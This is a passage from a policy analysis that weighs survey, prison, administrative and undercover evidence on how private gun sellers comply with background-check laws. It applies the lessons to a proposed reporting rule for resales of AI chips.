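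Some of the buyers in the 26 percent will have broken no law, so the figure is not a rate of lawbreaking. All of the states in question regulated private sales of handguns, but only 11 covered rifles and shotguns. The researchers also assumed that people had acquired their gun in the state where they now lived. Other buyers may have broken the law without knowing it. *Knowledge of State Gun Laws Among US Adults in Gun-Owning Households*, a 2019 survey, found that 11 percent of gun owners wrongly believed that their state did not require checks on private sales, and many more were unsure. Official counts of checks in these states give a better idea of compliance.

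The 50 percent figure for all private purchases has a different flaw. Miller and colleagues counted every purchase at a gun show or online as private, although licensed dealers also sell there and must run checks. Some of the "private" purchases with a check were therefore from dealers, so probably more than half of truly private purchases go unchecked. The 77 percent figure for purchases from friends and acquaintances avoids most of this problem, because few people are friends with a gun dealer.

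### Newer surveys

No newer national estimate seems to have replaced the 22 percent, though several surveys could have supplied one. The 2021 National Firearms Survey, from the same group of researchers, is known mainly for counting 7.5 million new owners between January 2019 and April 2021. Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025* cites that count but takes the share of guns acquired without a check from the 2017 paper. William English of Georgetown University runs a separate survey under the same name and published a second wave in 2026. NRA Women's *2026 National Firearms Survey* (2026) highlighted the finding that nearly half of gun owners were women.

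The Harvard and Northeastern researchers surveyed the country again in December 2024. The first results, which appeared in March 2026, show that an estimated 29.8 million adults acquired guns from 2021 to 2024, including 11.2 million new owners (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *Nearly 30 million acquire guns amid pandemic, including 11 million first-time owners*). An updated estimate of unchecked acquisitions would need to cover this period and these people, but none of the six papers in Harvard Injury Control Research Center's *A Half Dozen New HICRC Journal Articles Have Already Been Published* (2026) is about unchecked acquisitions in general.

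One of the six, *Privately made firearm in the US* (2026), does give a figure for a small part of the market, guns that people make from kits, unfinished parts or 3D-printed components. It found that 67 percent of owners who had acquired such a gun in the past two years had undergone a check, so about a third had not. The group had only 40 people, and the interval for the 67 percent runs from 49 to 82 percent.

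Meanwhile, the meaning of the old figure has started to shift, much as that of the 40 percent did. Everytown presents it as the share of Americans who got their most recent gun without a check, leaving out the two-year limit. Without that limit, Miller and colleagues' figure was 42 percent.

### What prisoners said

The pattern is nearly reversed among people who went on to commit crimes. *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes* (Alper and Glaze, 2019) reports a 2016 survey by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the Justice Department's statistical agency. Interviewers met in person with 24,848 state and federal prisoners, about a fifth of whom had carried a gun during the crime that put them in prison.

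Of the armed prisoners who gave a source, 43 percent had got the gun "off the street" or from the underground market, 25 percent had got it from a relative or friend or as a gift, and 6 percent had stolen it. Some had found it at the scene or got it from an accomplice who brought it. Ten percent had used a retail source (a shop, pawnshop, flea market or gun show), including less than 1 percent who had used a gun show. Only 7 percent said they had bought the gun from a licensed dealer who ran a check. In the 2015 survey of owners, 78 percent of those who had recently acquired a gun had gone through some form of check.

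These answers are incomplete too, since about one in ten armed state prisoners and one in seven armed federal prisoners gave no usable source. The "street" category is also vaguer than the report's description of it as "illegal sources". One option on the questionnaire was "off the street or from a drug dealer". A prisoner who bought a pistol from a stranger in a parking lot would presumably choose that option, even if the stranger was an ordinary owner selling under the federal exemption.

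Cook, Susan Parker and Harold Pollack interviewed far fewer people in more detail. In the fall of 2013 they spoke with 99 inmates of Cook County Jail in Chicago, guaranteeing them anonymity. The sheriff had selected inmates with a history of guns and gangs, so the group does not represent the jail's population or criminals in general. Only two of the 99 had bought their gun at a store, according to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper. Cook (2015) added in *Observations on Underground Gun Markets* that about three quarters of the guns came from people in the inmates' social network. Some 60 percent of the transactions were cash sales or trades, and most of the rest were sharing, holding or gifts. Inmates had rarely stolen the guns themselves.

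### Why owners and offenders differ

One reason is that most gun owners can pass a check and have little reason to avoid a shop, while a convicted felon who tries to buy there will probably be turned away. To that extent, the low share of prisoners who bought their guns at retail is a sign that dealers' checks work.

The surveys also cover different transfers in a gun's history. Surveys of owners pick up many first sales, while offenders describe the last transfer, in which they got the gun. In Chicago, the guns that police recovered from gang members had a median age of 11.6 years, and only a tenth were less than two years old, yet gang members had typically held them for just a few months. Nearly all these guns were first sold by a licensed dealer, mostly lawfully, and then passed through several owners. Cook's slides list a data source for each stage of this chain, but the entry for the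 private sales in the middle is "Data not usually available."

Asking owners better questions would not fill that gap, because the sales that matter are too rare. In *How dangerous people get their weapons in America*, an article for The Conversation, Cook roughly estimates their number. Criminals commit about 500,000 violent crimes with guns a year. If they use each gun in two of those crimes, then 250,000 transfers a year arm robbers and attackers, while licensed dealers sell upwards of 20 million guns. Cook says that nobody knows the true number of crimes per gun. But if the estimate is anywhere near right, the transfers that arm violent offenders equal about 1 percent of dealer sales. In a survey of ordinary owners, a respondent error rate of 1 or 2 percent would therefore produce as many false cases as real ones.

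### If criminals buy illegally anyway

The National Rifle Association argues from the prison surveys that criminals already get their guns in ways that no background check can stop, so a check on private sales would burden only the law-abiding. NRA-ILA's *Criminals Don't Get Guns From Legal Sources* (2015) drew this conclusion from the Chicago interviews. NRA (2024) cited the 2016 survey to claim that 75 percent of armed prisoners had got their guns in ways that a check was unlikely to stop. It added that nearly half of the trafficking investigations in a 2000 ATF report involved straw purchases, in which someone who can pass the check buys a gun for someone who can't. NSSF, the gun industry's trade association, cites the figure of less than 1 percent for gun shows to deny that a "gun show loophole" exists.

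The exemption applies wherever a private owner sells a gun, including at home, but the gun-show figure counts only sales at gun shows. NSSF still has a fair point about the slogan. If private sales happened only at gun shows, banning them there would do little.

The 75 percent figure is less solid. It is the sum of three categories in the 2016 survey: theft (6.4 percent), the street and underground market (43.2 percent), and relatives, friends and gifts (25.3 percent). A third of the total is therefore transfers between people who know each other, which a universal check law is meant to cover. The dispute is over whether such a law would work on these transfers, so they can't count as evidence that it wouldn't.

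The main reply is *Legal status and source of offenders' firearms* (Vittes, Vernick and Webster, 2012). It used the 2004 edition of the prison survey to identify 253 people who had committed crimes with guns in the 13 states with the loosest ownership rules. Of these, 102 had been barred from having a gun at the time. Only four of the 102 (3.9 percent) had got the gun from a licensed dealer. The other 96.1 percent had got it from a supplier who was not legally required to run a check. Gun-control advocates conclude that the exemption is how barred people arm themselves.

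That conclusion goes too far in the other direction, because a "supplier not required to conduct a background check" could also be a theft victim or a drug dealer. Even Miller and colleagues make this mistake when they cite the 96 percent as the share who had used an unlicensed private seller. Across the whole sample of 253, about 34 percent had got the gun from friends or family and 30 percent from drug dealers or other black-market sources. Friends and family might respond to a new law, but the black-market sources are already breaking several existing ones.

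The argument therefore depends on how many sellers in the chain would obey a duty to check, or fear breaking it. A friend who doesn't know that the buyer has a felony record would find out from the check. A friend who does know is already committing a federal crime by selling, but the prosecutor has to prove that knowledge. Under a universal check law, it would be enough in many cases to prove that no check took place. A street dealer will ignore the law. The prison surveys do not show how many of the respondents' suppliers were of each type. They only break down the 25 percent from relatives, friends and gifts: 8 points were purchases or trades, 6.5 were loans or rentals, and nearly 11 were gifts or guns that someone had bought for the prisoner. A law limited to sales would not cover most of these transfers.

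The street dealer may have got the gun through a trafficker who bought it from an earlier owner, no questions asked. A background check on that earlier sale could have kept the gun out of the illegal market, even if the street dealer ignored the law. This is the best argument for closing the exemption, but the prison surveys can neither confirm nor refute it because they record only the last transfer. A trafficker who lost access to private sellers might turn to theft and straw purchases, which already supply the same market.

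The Chicago interviews give some evidence that illegal gun sellers respond to legal risk rather than ignore the law. Inmates who had sold guns described dealing only with people they knew, and Cook concluded that underground sellers are "keenly aware of legal risks, and adapt to them". An outsider may therefore find it hard to get a gun at all. The evidence is limited because it comes from a few dozen men in a city with unusually strict enforcement.

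Vittes and colleagues also found that, among the offenders who could lawfully own a gun and so could presumably have passed a check, only one in five had gone to a licensed dealer. The researchers suggest that the others may have wanted to avoid a record that led back to them. A friend's gun may also have been cheaper or easier to get. If the record did put them off, then keeping records pushes some buyers who would pass a check toward sellers who keep no records.

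A chip notification rule would face both effects. The last seller before a smuggled server crosses the border probably knows where it is going and will file a false report or none. BIS would have to get its information from earlier owners who sell in good faith, such as a cloud company clearing out old equipment. Nobody has data on these intermediate sales in the gun market. For chips, the sellers' invoices should provide the data, if BIS can get it before the server is sold again.

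## Official records: whether private sellers comply when the law covers them

Surveys depend on what gun owners remember and choose to admit. Official records from states with universal background check laws provide a second measure. These laws require private sales to go through a dealer, and each sale that does adds one check to the FBI's count. If most private sellers obey, the count should jump once the law takes effect. If it stays flat, either sellers are ignoring the law or there were few unchecked sales to begin with.

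### How large a rise to expect

Castillo-Carniglia, Kagawa and colleagues (2018), in *Comprehensive background check policy and firearm background checks in three US states*, estimated how much background checks would increase if everyone obeyed a law requiring them for private transfers. They used survey estimates that 36 to 40 percent of gun transfers are private and that 43 percent of private transfers involve a check even in states that don't require one. If 36 of every 100 transfers are private, about 15 of those already have a check and 21 do not, so full compliance would raise the number of checks from 79 to 100, or by about 26 percent. With 40 private transfers, the increase would be about 30 percent. The researchers expected around 27 percent.

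That is probably too high. The laws exempt some transfers, such as gifts from family members in Washington State (The Trace, 2016). In the 2015 survey of gun owners, only 13 percent of recent *purchases* were made without a background check. Checking those too would raise the number of checks per 100 purchases from 87 to 100, or by 15 percent, so even perfect compliance might produce a fairly modest rise.

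### Delaware, Washington and Colorado

Delaware and Colorado extended background checks to private sales in July 2013, and Washington followed in December 2014. Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues estimated how many checks each state would have run without its law, because gun buying rises and falls for many reasons and simply comparing the months before and after would be misleading. Using monthly FBI data from 1999 through 2016, they built a "synthetic control" for each state, a weighted average of states drawn from 29 that had no such law. They chose the weights so that the average tracked the state's own rate of checks before the law. The estimated effect is the difference between the state's actual rate and its synthetic control's rate after the law began. To see how large a difference could arise by chance, they repeated the calculation for each of the 29 states as if it had passed a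 law.

Delaware's checks were 22 to 34 percent above the synthetic control, depending on the type of gun. None of the 29 other states had as large a change for rifles and shotguns, and only two had a larger one for handguns. In Washington and Colorado, the gaps were no bigger than those in states that had not changed their laws. A different method, using nearby states for comparison, gave similar results, except that Washington's handgun checks were 16 percent lower than expected.

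Delaware's rise was about the size the researchers had predicted, but it began roughly ten months after the law took effect. They could not find out why, because repeated requests to state agencies produced no information about how Delaware had carried out the law.

For the other two states, the researchers considered low compliance a plausible explanation. Gun owners in Washington held an "I will not comply" rally at the state capitol, where they openly traded guns without background checks, and some gun shows encouraged sellers to do the same. The rally proves that some sellers defied the law, but we can't estimate from it how many did.

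Alternatively, there may have been few private sales to check. In Colorado, private sales accounted for only about 5 percent of handgun checks after the law took effect, and the study could not have detected a rise smaller than that. But the 5 percent includes only sellers who went to a dealer, so it would be just as low if private sales were common and most sellers skipped the check. Colorado had also required checks on private sales at gun shows since 2000. After 2013, checks on those sales fell while checks on other private sales rose, so some of the apparently new checks may have replaced checks at gun shows.

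A longer follow-up found slightly more evidence of compliance. *Effect on background checks of newly-enacted comprehensive background check policies* (Castillo-Carniglia, Webster and Wintemute, 2019) extended the handgun data through 2018 and added Oregon, whose law dates from August 2015. Oregon's checks were 18 percent above its synthetic control. Only two of 27 comparison states had a larger change, giving a p-value of 0.074, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Washington's rise was 4 percent, which could easily be chance. But private sales grew from 1.3 percent of Washington's checks in the first year to 4.8 percent in the last, which the researchers interpreted as sellers gradually adapting. Slow adaptation is plausible because a person may face this duty only once in ten years.

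### Predicted and counted checks

Colorado's legislative analysts predicted that the law would bring 420,000 extra checks over two years. The Durango Herald, citing an Associated Press analysis, put the first-year count at 13,600, against a forecast of 210,000. According to the NRA, those 13,600 checks were about 4 percent of the 311,000 that Colorado ran that year. Reason's *Firearm Folly* added that the 13,600 included gun-show sales, which already required a check before the law.

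Much of the shortfall probably comes from the forecast, so it doesn't show that more than nine in ten private sellers broke the law. CBS News reported that the analysts had relied on the claim that 40 percent of gun sales are private and unchecked. If that were true, full compliance would add two checks for every three that dealers already ran, or about 200,000 a year in Colorado. With the 2015 survey's figure of 13 percent, it would add about 45,000. Measured against that lower number, roughly three in ten sellers complied, or fewer if one subtracts the gun-show sales.

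Kleck (2021), in *Compliance with universal background check gun laws*, estimated compliance by comparing the recorded number of checks on private transfers with estimates of all private acquisitions. By this estimate, only 10.6 percent of private transfers in Colorado in 2019 and 3.5 percent in Oregon in 2017 had a state-mandated check. If the estimates of acquisitions include family gifts that the laws exempt, real compliance was higher.

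Kleck's figure for Oregon is hard to reconcile with the state's 18 percent rise. Even if 40 percent of Oregon's transfers were private, checks on 3.5 percent of them would add only 1.4 checks per 100 transfers, a rise of about 2 percent. Either most of the 18 percent rise had some other cause, or many checks on private sales were recorded as ordinary dealer sales.

Buyers themselves report far more checks. In the 2015 survey, 26 percent of private buyers in states with such laws said they had gone without one. Later survey estimates, cited in *Individual, firearm, and purchasing characteristics associated with risk of firearm-related violent crime*, put the share at about 40 percent. Even then, most private buyers would be getting a check, whereas by Kleck's figures hardly any do. Some buyers may claim a check that never happened, and the 2015 survey counted some purchases from dealers as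 private. California has required checks on private sales since 1991, yet in a 2018 survey described by The Journalist's Resource, 17 percent of owners who had bought their latest gun in the state since then reported no check. Compliance is clearly incomplete, but nobody knows whether the rate is closer to a tenth or two thirds.

The people who comply are also unlikely to be typical. *Individual, firearm, and purchasing characteristics* found that buyers in recorded private transfers had a 17 percent lower risk of later arrest for violent gun crime than customers in ordinary shop sales, after allowing for criminal history. The researchers were not surprised, since these buyers had gone out of their way to obey the law. Colorado's checks on private sales away from gun shows did block 198 sales, about 1.4 percent of those checked, according to The Trace. But the records mostly describe the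 sellers and buyers whom the police have least reason to look for. A chip notification rule that relied on people choosing to report honestly would have the same bias.

The laws may have little effect on crime if many private sales still go unchecked, and researchers have struggled to find an effect. In *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies*, Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues (2026) detected no change in gun robberies or gun assaults in Colorado, Delaware, Oregon, Vermont and Washington through 2020. They estimated that gun robberies rose by 0.5 per 100,000 people, but the interval ran from a fall of 9.7 to a rise of 8.4. The average rate was around 30, so the data are also consistent with a fall of almost a third. The study is therefore weak evidence that the laws have no effect, though it offers no support for a large benefit.

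### Crime guns in Massachusetts

Massachusetts requires private sellers to report each transfer to the state and owners to report losses and thefts. An ATF trace usually ends at the first retail buyer, but police who recover a gun in Massachusetts can use these reports to look for later owners. Braga and Hureau (2015), in *Strong Gun Laws Are Not Enough*, compared ATF traces of handguns recovered in Boston with the state's transfer records. They concluded that private transfer laws need "vigorous enforcement of reporting requirements" to reduce gun crime.

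According to the Massachusetts Executive Office of Public Safety and Security's *Recovery of Crime Guns in Massachusetts 2022* (2023), police reported 2,419 crime guns that year, and officials found 438 of them by searching for serial numbers in the state's transaction database. The other four fifths had no Massachusetts record, but private sellers in the state are not to blame for most of that. *How Criminals Get Their Guns* (Braga, 2026) reports that 67 percent of traced crime guns in Massachusetts were first sold in another state, where Massachusetts law does not apply. About 13 percent of the guns recovered in 2022 were homemade or "ghost" guns, which usually have no serial number.

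The 438 guns in the database say more about compliance. Between them they had 636 records:

| Type of record | Number |
|---|---|
| Sale, mostly by dealers | 467 |
| Personal sale or transfer | 116 |
| Registration | 52 |
| Loss or theft | 1 |

Each of the 438 guns has at least one record. The remaining 198 records can cover at most 198 guns, so at least 240 guns, more than half, have only one. But Braga notes that nationally, police recover only 12 percent of traced crime guns from the original purchaser. If the same were true of these guns, about 385 of them would have left their first owner, and at least 187 of those would have no second record.

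A missing record does not prove that someone sold a gun illegally, because the gun may have been stolen or lent. Some owners are straw buyers, who pass the gun on within days and have a strong reason not to report it. Thefts seem to be missing from the database. Police listed 201 of the 2,419 guns as lost or stolen, but the database held only one report of a loss or theft. Some of those thefts presumably happened in other states.

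Boston's mayor and police commissioner responded to the missing records with a campaign urging legal gun owners to use the state's online reporting system. A Ricochet writer objected in *Now, If You'll Just Sign and Date Here, Mr. Criminal …* that better records still would not show a gun's illegal sales, and that years might pass between its last legal transfer and its seizure. That is true, but an investigator who starts from the last legal owner has fewer years to account for than one who starts from the first.

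California's records suggest how much recording resales might help. Private sales there go through dealers, and the state keeps the records centrally. *Purchaser, firearm, and retailer characteristics associated with crime gun recovery* examined 38,462 handguns that police recovered in crimes after a recorded sale in California. The median time from the last known purchase to recovery was 2.07 years, compared with about three and a half years in ATF's national data. The samples differ too much to attribute the whole difference to resale records, since the national figure includes older guns and all types of firearm.

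### Prosecutions and refusals

Prosecutors rarely charge private sellers. A year after Washington's background check law took effect, Northwest News Network's *One Year Later, No Reports Of Prosecutions Under Wash. Background Check Law* (2015) found no reports of arrests or prosecutions under it, although dealers had run more than 4,500 checks on private sales between March and November. Jenkins's *Gun Theft At Cabela's Triggers Second Prosecution Under Background Check Law* (2017) reported two prosecutions by October 2017. One involved a gun later used in a murder, and the other arose from a theft at a sporting goods store. Without those more serious crimes, both unreported transfers would probably have gone unnoticed.

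Washington is not unusual. *Factors that may influence uptake of private party background checks* covers the 19 states that had universal background check laws in 2019, where the median maximum penalties were 12 months in prison and a $5,000 fine. But in the five states and New York City for which the researchers had prosecution data, the chance of prosecution was "extremely low". They also found plenty of information on how to sell a gun legally but little that tried to persuade owners to run a check. They argue that people skip a tiresome procedure when they feel neither legal nor social pressure to follow it.

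In Colorado, many county law enforcement officials reportedly refused to enforce the private-sale law, and some dealers would not process background checks for private sales. Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the flat count. Even willing sellers near those dealers would have found it harder to obey the law. In Washington, police announced in advance that they would not arrest anyone for selling guns at the protest rally.

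Lack of evidence only partly explains why there are so few cases. When a dealer's check turns up a felony conviction that the buyer denied on the form, investigators have a name, a date and a signed false statement. Yet authorities prosecute only a small percentage of such buyers, the congressional audit agency GAO found in *Few Individuals Denied Firearms Purchases Are Prosecuted* (2018). Prosecutors have other priorities, and these can change. Straw purchase prosecutions rose significantly in Pennsylvania after the state introduced a five-year minimum sentence for repeated straw purchases in 2012, according to *Changes in the legal environment and enforcement of firearm transfer laws* (Crifasi, Merrill-Francis and colleagues, 2018). In Maryland, where the study looked only at violations of the background check law, prosecutions fell, WHYY reported in *Study: With mandatory sentencing, Pa.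 straw purchase prosecutions up*. A straw purchase at a shop leaves a signed form, so it is much easier to prosecute than a private sale with no paperwork.

Gun owners' objections are partly practical. In the survey *Gun owners' assessment of gun safety policy*, 21.5 percent agreed that they would support a universal background check law only if it did not create a registry. For 25.7 percent, the condition was that NICS had to answer promptly, for instance within 72 hours, and for 25 percent it was that family members could transfer guns without going to a dealer. If the law did not exempt sales to family, 17 percent wanted private sellers to have their own access to NICS, with a red or green light for each buyer. The intervals around the first three figures overlap, so avoiding a registry was not clearly a more common condition than speed or convenience. A government could meet the practical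 conditions and still require the check, but ruling out a registry would be harder if enforcement depended on one.

### Does enforcement require a registry?

The NRA opposed Washington's law, calling it "a huge, unenforceable regulatory scheme", and gun-rights groups often argue that only registration could make this kind of law enforceable. KUNC's *Do Universal Background Checks Prevent Gun Violence* (2020) describes a related fear that these laws might lead to a federal registry for tracking private sales.

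The argument is that a prosecutor must prove that a particular person transferred a gun without a check after the law took effect. Suppose police find a pistol on someone who is not its first retail buyer. The holder can claim to have had it for years, and the first buyer can claim to have sold it before the law took effect. To disprove either story, the state would need to know who owned the pistol on the day the law took effect. Only a registry of all existing guns would show that, so legislators must either build one or accept a law they cannot enforce.

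This is convincing for guns that were already in private hands when the law began, but much less so for guns sold new afterwards. If a state's law dates from 2015 and a shop sold the pistol in 2018, the law covered any later sale in that state. A trace identifies the first buyer. If that person sold the pistol properly, a dealer has the form. If there is no form, the first buyer has to offer some other explanation, such as theft. The investigator can check this with dealers' own records and doesn't need a central list of owners. The share of guns that such a law covers from their first sale also grows every year. Braga reports that police recovered 46 percent of traced crime guns within three years of purchase, so three years after a law takes effect, nearly half of traces might involve guns first sold under it.

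The reply depends on dealers keeping those forms. ATF's 2026 proposal to let them destroy most private-sale forms after 90 days would weaken it badly, because investigators would soon be unable to tell a seller who had obeyed the law from one who had not. The first buyer can also falsely report a theft, and tracing the gun further requires each owner to identify the next. Private-sale laws can thus be enforced without a registry in some cases, mostly those involving newer guns and cooperative first buyers.

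A registry would not solve the problem alone either. Massachusetts already requires a report of every transfer, yet more than half of the crime guns in its database have only one record. Owners willing to skip a background check would presumably skip a report too. Some researchers would rather require buyers to get a police permit in advance, so that a private seller only has to look at it. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) compared 48 states and found lower gun homicide rates where buyers needed permits, but not where states had universal background checks alone. The comparison doesn't show whether better compliance was the reason.

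Existing stock should be a smaller problem for AI chips than for guns. The manufacturer knows the first buyer, and data centers replace their chips every few years, whereas a pistol can last for decades. A notification rule that recorded serial numbers at the first sale would miss chips sold before it began, but it would soon cover most of the hardware smugglers want.

### How a chain of reports decays

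Even if most sellers report their sales, the records become less likely to show every owner of an item each time it is resold. The records are complete only if every resale was reported. If each resale has the same probability p of being reported, independently of the others, the probability of a complete record after n resales is pⁿ. With p = 0.78, the probability after three resales is 0.78³, or about 47 percent.

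The 0.78 is only an illustration, taken from the share of recent gun acquirers in the 2015 survey who had undergone a background check. The table adds three other rates: a higher one, the 60 percent implied by the later surveys of private buyers, and Kleck's estimate for Colorado.

| Probability of a report at each resale | Intact after 1 resale | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
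| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 77% |
| 78% | 78% | 61% | 47% | 29% |
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 22% | 8% |
| 10.6% | 10.6% | 1.1% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The assumption that each resale is reported independently of the others is probably false for guns. If 78 percent of guns circulated only among people who always report and 22 percent only among people who never do, the average reporting rate would still be 78 percent, but 78 percent of the chains would be intact after three resales instead of 47 percent. The records would be more complete overall, but they would contain nothing about the guns that circulate among people who avoid reporting, which are the ones police are most likely to be looking for.

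If an item's most recent resale was reported, the government knows who has it now, even if earlier resales were not reported. Under the same assumptions, it knows the current holder 78 percent of the time, however often the item has changed hands. That may be enough for an agency that mainly wants to know where chips are, but an investigator who wants to know who diverted a chip also needs records of the earlier resales.

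Requiring both the buyer and the seller to report would make it more likely that a resale is recorded. If each reports with a probability of 0.78, independently of the other, at least one report arrives for 95 percent of resales, and 86 percent of chains remain unbroken after three resales. In a smuggling sale, however, both parties have a reason not to report, so the second report would add little.

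## Undercover purchases and counts of online gun advertisements

Investigators who pose as buyers can observe sales that leave no record. New York City did this at gun shows in 2009 and online in 2011. Both times, about six in ten private sellers agreed to sell to a buyer who said he probably couldn't pass a background check. A few years later, Congress's auditors at GAO tried to buy guns through ordinary websites and got none.

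These tests checked whether sellers respect one limit of the federal exemption, the ban on selling to anyone they have reasonable cause to believe is barred from having a gun. The undercover buyers gave sellers such cause to see whether they would still sell. None of the tests measured how often sellers use the exemption.

### New York City's buyers

For the 2009 test, private investigators with cameras hidden in caps and purses visited seven gun shows in Ohio, Tennessee and Nevada. According to the City of New York's *Gun Show Undercover* (2009), the buyer followed a script, asking whether the seller was licensed, agreeing on a price, confirming that there would be no background check, and then saying, "That's good because I probably couldn't pass one." Some sellers then refused, one of them explaining, "I'm kind of obligated not to," but 19 of 30 private sellers sold anyway. Two of the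 19 sold at more than one show, and the investigators bought 22 guns in 33 attempts.

The sellers were much stricter about the ban on selling to residents of other states. Twenty-nine of the 30 asked to see a driver's license, including at least 18 of the 19 who went on to sell. Two mentioned that federal agents had enforced the residency rule at gun shows. The rule is easy to follow because a driver's license shows where the buyer lives, and some sellers evidently thought they might be watched. Small sellers of AI chips might also comply more readily with a notification rule if it required something this quick to verify.

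Licensed dealers did worse in a separate test. A man chose a pistol and haggled over it, a woman who had taken no part in the negotiation filled in the form, and the man paid and left with the gun. Sixteen of 17 dealers allowed this apparent straw purchase, though the investigators had picked dealers who looked vulnerable to it. In a real straw purchase, the dealer would have had a complete record with the wrong buyer's name on it. A broker could likewise file a correct-looking report of a chip sale to a front company.

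New York City repeated the private-seller test at a Phoenix gun show in January 2011. The Arizona edition of the city's *Gun Show Undercover* reports that two sellers sold pistols to an investigator after hearing the same remark.

Later that year its investigators contacted 125 private sellers in 14 states who advertised on ten websites. According to the City of New York's *Point, Click, Fire* (2011), 77 of them (62 percent) agreed to sell after the buyer made the remark. The investigators asked only five to meet and hand over the gun, and all five did. Some of the others might have backed out when they met the buyer. Even if only 55 percent of such sellers would complete the sale, all five in a group of five would do so about one time in twenty. The news report *NYC-Paid Investigators Buy Guns Online Across US* said the operation cost $290,000.

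### GAO's buyers

Three Democratic members of Congress asked GAO to find out whether private sellers would knowingly sell to barred people online. For GAO's *Internet Firearm Sales* (2017), agents answered advertisements on ordinary gun forums and classified sites and used one of five stories. They presented themselves as felons, as people with a history of domestic violence, as drug users, as veterans with a dishonorable discharge, or as people who had renounced their citizenship or were in the country unlawfully. The 72 attempts ended as follows:

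| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Seller would not ship a gun | 29 |
| Seller refused after hearing why the buyer was barred | 27 |
| Seller appeared to be running a scam | 11 |
| Website froze the agent's account | 5 |

In two of the scams, the agents paid and received nothing.

NRA-ILA's *You've Got Fail* (2018) celebrated that the agents had failed "exactly 100% of the time" and concluded that private sellers would not knowingly arm a barred buyer. The agents did fail every time, but only the 27 refusals in the second row are clear evidence for that conclusion. Someone who won't ship a gun might still sell one face to face. Even if the 27 were a random sample of online sellers, none out of 27 would be consistent with about one seller in ten being willing to sell to a barred buyer. GAO called its results illustrative and not generalizable.

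On the dark web, which people can reach only with special software, GAO's agents bought two guns in seven attempts. One was an AR-15 rifle with its serial number removed, and the other was an Uzi that the seller advertised as fully automatic. The agents didn't tell these sellers whether they were barred from buying guns, so the result doesn't measure how often barred buyers succeed. It does show that a buyer could get a gun by mail from someone who was probably already breaking several laws. In 2001, GAO had approached two private sellers who advertised on the ordinary web. Both were willing to complete the sale in person, but GAO did not complete either purchase.

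### Why the results differ so much

A seller who wants the money can choose to hear "I probably couldn't pass one" as a joke or as a worry about an old arrest. GAO's agents were too frank to be misunderstood that way. Such frankness would be odd in a real criminal, so an unscrupulous seller may have suspected a trap. The men in the Chicago jail interviews who had sold guns illegally dealt only with people they knew.

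New York City's undercover online buyers offered to meet in person and pay cash, whereas GAO's often asked for the gun to be shipped. A seller might refuse to ship even to an honest buyer, because a sale between residents of different states generally has to go through a licensed dealer. GAO noted that the city's report did not show how people barred from having guns could get them by mail. Moms Demand Action, a group allied with Everytown, replied to GAO that people who find each other on these sites usually complete the sale offline. If so, GAO mostly tested an unusual kind of sale.

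New York also looked for sellers who were likely to break the law. It chose states that supply many of the guns used in crimes elsewhere, and favored shows near cities with gang violence. Its investigators approached private sellers who seemed to be dealing without a license, for instance because they had price tags or new guns in boxes. NRA-ILA's *Newspapers Gush Over Bloomberg's Latest* (2009) correctly objected that the test "determined nothing" about gun-show sellers in general. The city counted 312 private sellers across the seven shows, including some people more than once, and the investigators made 33 attempts. The share willing to sell could have been anywhere from 7 percent, if everyone they passed over would have refused, to 96 percent, if all of those people would have agreed.

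For the online test, the city picked websites that asked users for little identification, and sellers who posted often or offered gun models common in crime. The share who agreed ranged from 54 percent of 63 sellers on Armslist, a classified site for guns, to 82 percent of 17 on Craigslist. Craigslist bans gun advertisements, so its sellers were already breaking the site's rules. GAO instead chose recent ads within a set price range from sites with many listings.

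The two sponsors also had different aims. Mayor Michael Bloomberg's administration wanted to show how easily criminals can buy guns. Seeking out careless sellers suited that aim, since a buyer barred from owning guns would do the same. Both of the city's main reports end with a call for checks on private sales, and Bloomberg later helped fund Everytown with $50 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gun-control group moves to curb illegal Internet gun sales* (2015).

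Such a buyer needs only one willing seller. If one in ten sellers is willing, roughly the highest rate consistent with GAO's 27 refusals, a buyer who approaches ten at random has a 65 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a buyer who approaches twenty has an 88 percent chance. At New York's rate of 62 percent, a buyer who approaches three has about a 95 percent chance. High average compliance does little to stop a persistent buyer unless each refusal has consequences for the buyer, as when websites froze accounts in GAO's test. Chip smugglers can also approach many sellers, and they need few willing ones because one seller may have hundreds of chips.

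### Tests where the law required a check

New York State has required background checks on private sales at gun shows since 2000, according to Security Magazine. In 2011, Attorney General Eric Schneiderman sent undercover buyers to shows in six counties (listed in the Riverhead News-Review, 2011) and charged ten sellers with skipping the check. Some buyers had told the seller that there was an order of protection against them, according to the press release reprinted in AmmoLand's *NY Attorney General Schneiderman Announces Results Of Statewide Undercover Gun Show Investigation* (2011). The offense is a misdemeanor punishable by up to a year in prison, Newsday reported.

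The ten cases show that some sellers were still ignoring the law when dealing with strangers eleven years after it took effect. We can't calculate a rate of lawbreaking from them without also knowing how many sellers insisted on a check.

Long Island Exchange's *Schneiderman Announces Agreements With 23 Gun Show Operators Statewide* reports that operators running over 80 percent of the state's gun shows agreed to tag every gun that a private seller brought in. The first tag carries the owner's name and the serial number, and a second is added when a buyer passes the background check. At the exit, the operator can see whether a gun has changed hands and whether there was a check, so detecting a missing check doesn't depend on the buyer or seller reporting it. This works only because guns leave the show through an exit where the operator can inspect them. For AI chips, a factory's list of serial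 numbers could provide the entry count, but there is no similar exit where someone inspects the chips.

Everytown's *Unchecked* (2021) comes closer to measuring how often sellers comply. In 2018, its investigators wrote to 150 unlicensed sellers on Armslist in seven states and asked how the sale would work. In Colorado and Oregon, which require background checks on private sales, 84 percent said the buyer would need one. In the four states without such a law, only 6 percent did. The seventh state, North Carolina, required checks only for handguns. The investigators gave sellers no cause for suspicion and, if asked, answered truthfully that they could pass a check.

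If the 150 sellers were spread evenly, about 43 were in Colorado and Oregon, which gives the 84 percent a margin of sampling error of about 11 points. The 78-point difference between the two groups of states is far too large to be due to chance. Other differences between the states are unlikely to explain all of it, so the laws probably change what sellers tell strangers. Their effect on what sellers then do is less certain, because the investigators did not complete these sales. The investigators did buy two guns in Ohio, which had no such law, and each handover took less than three minutes.

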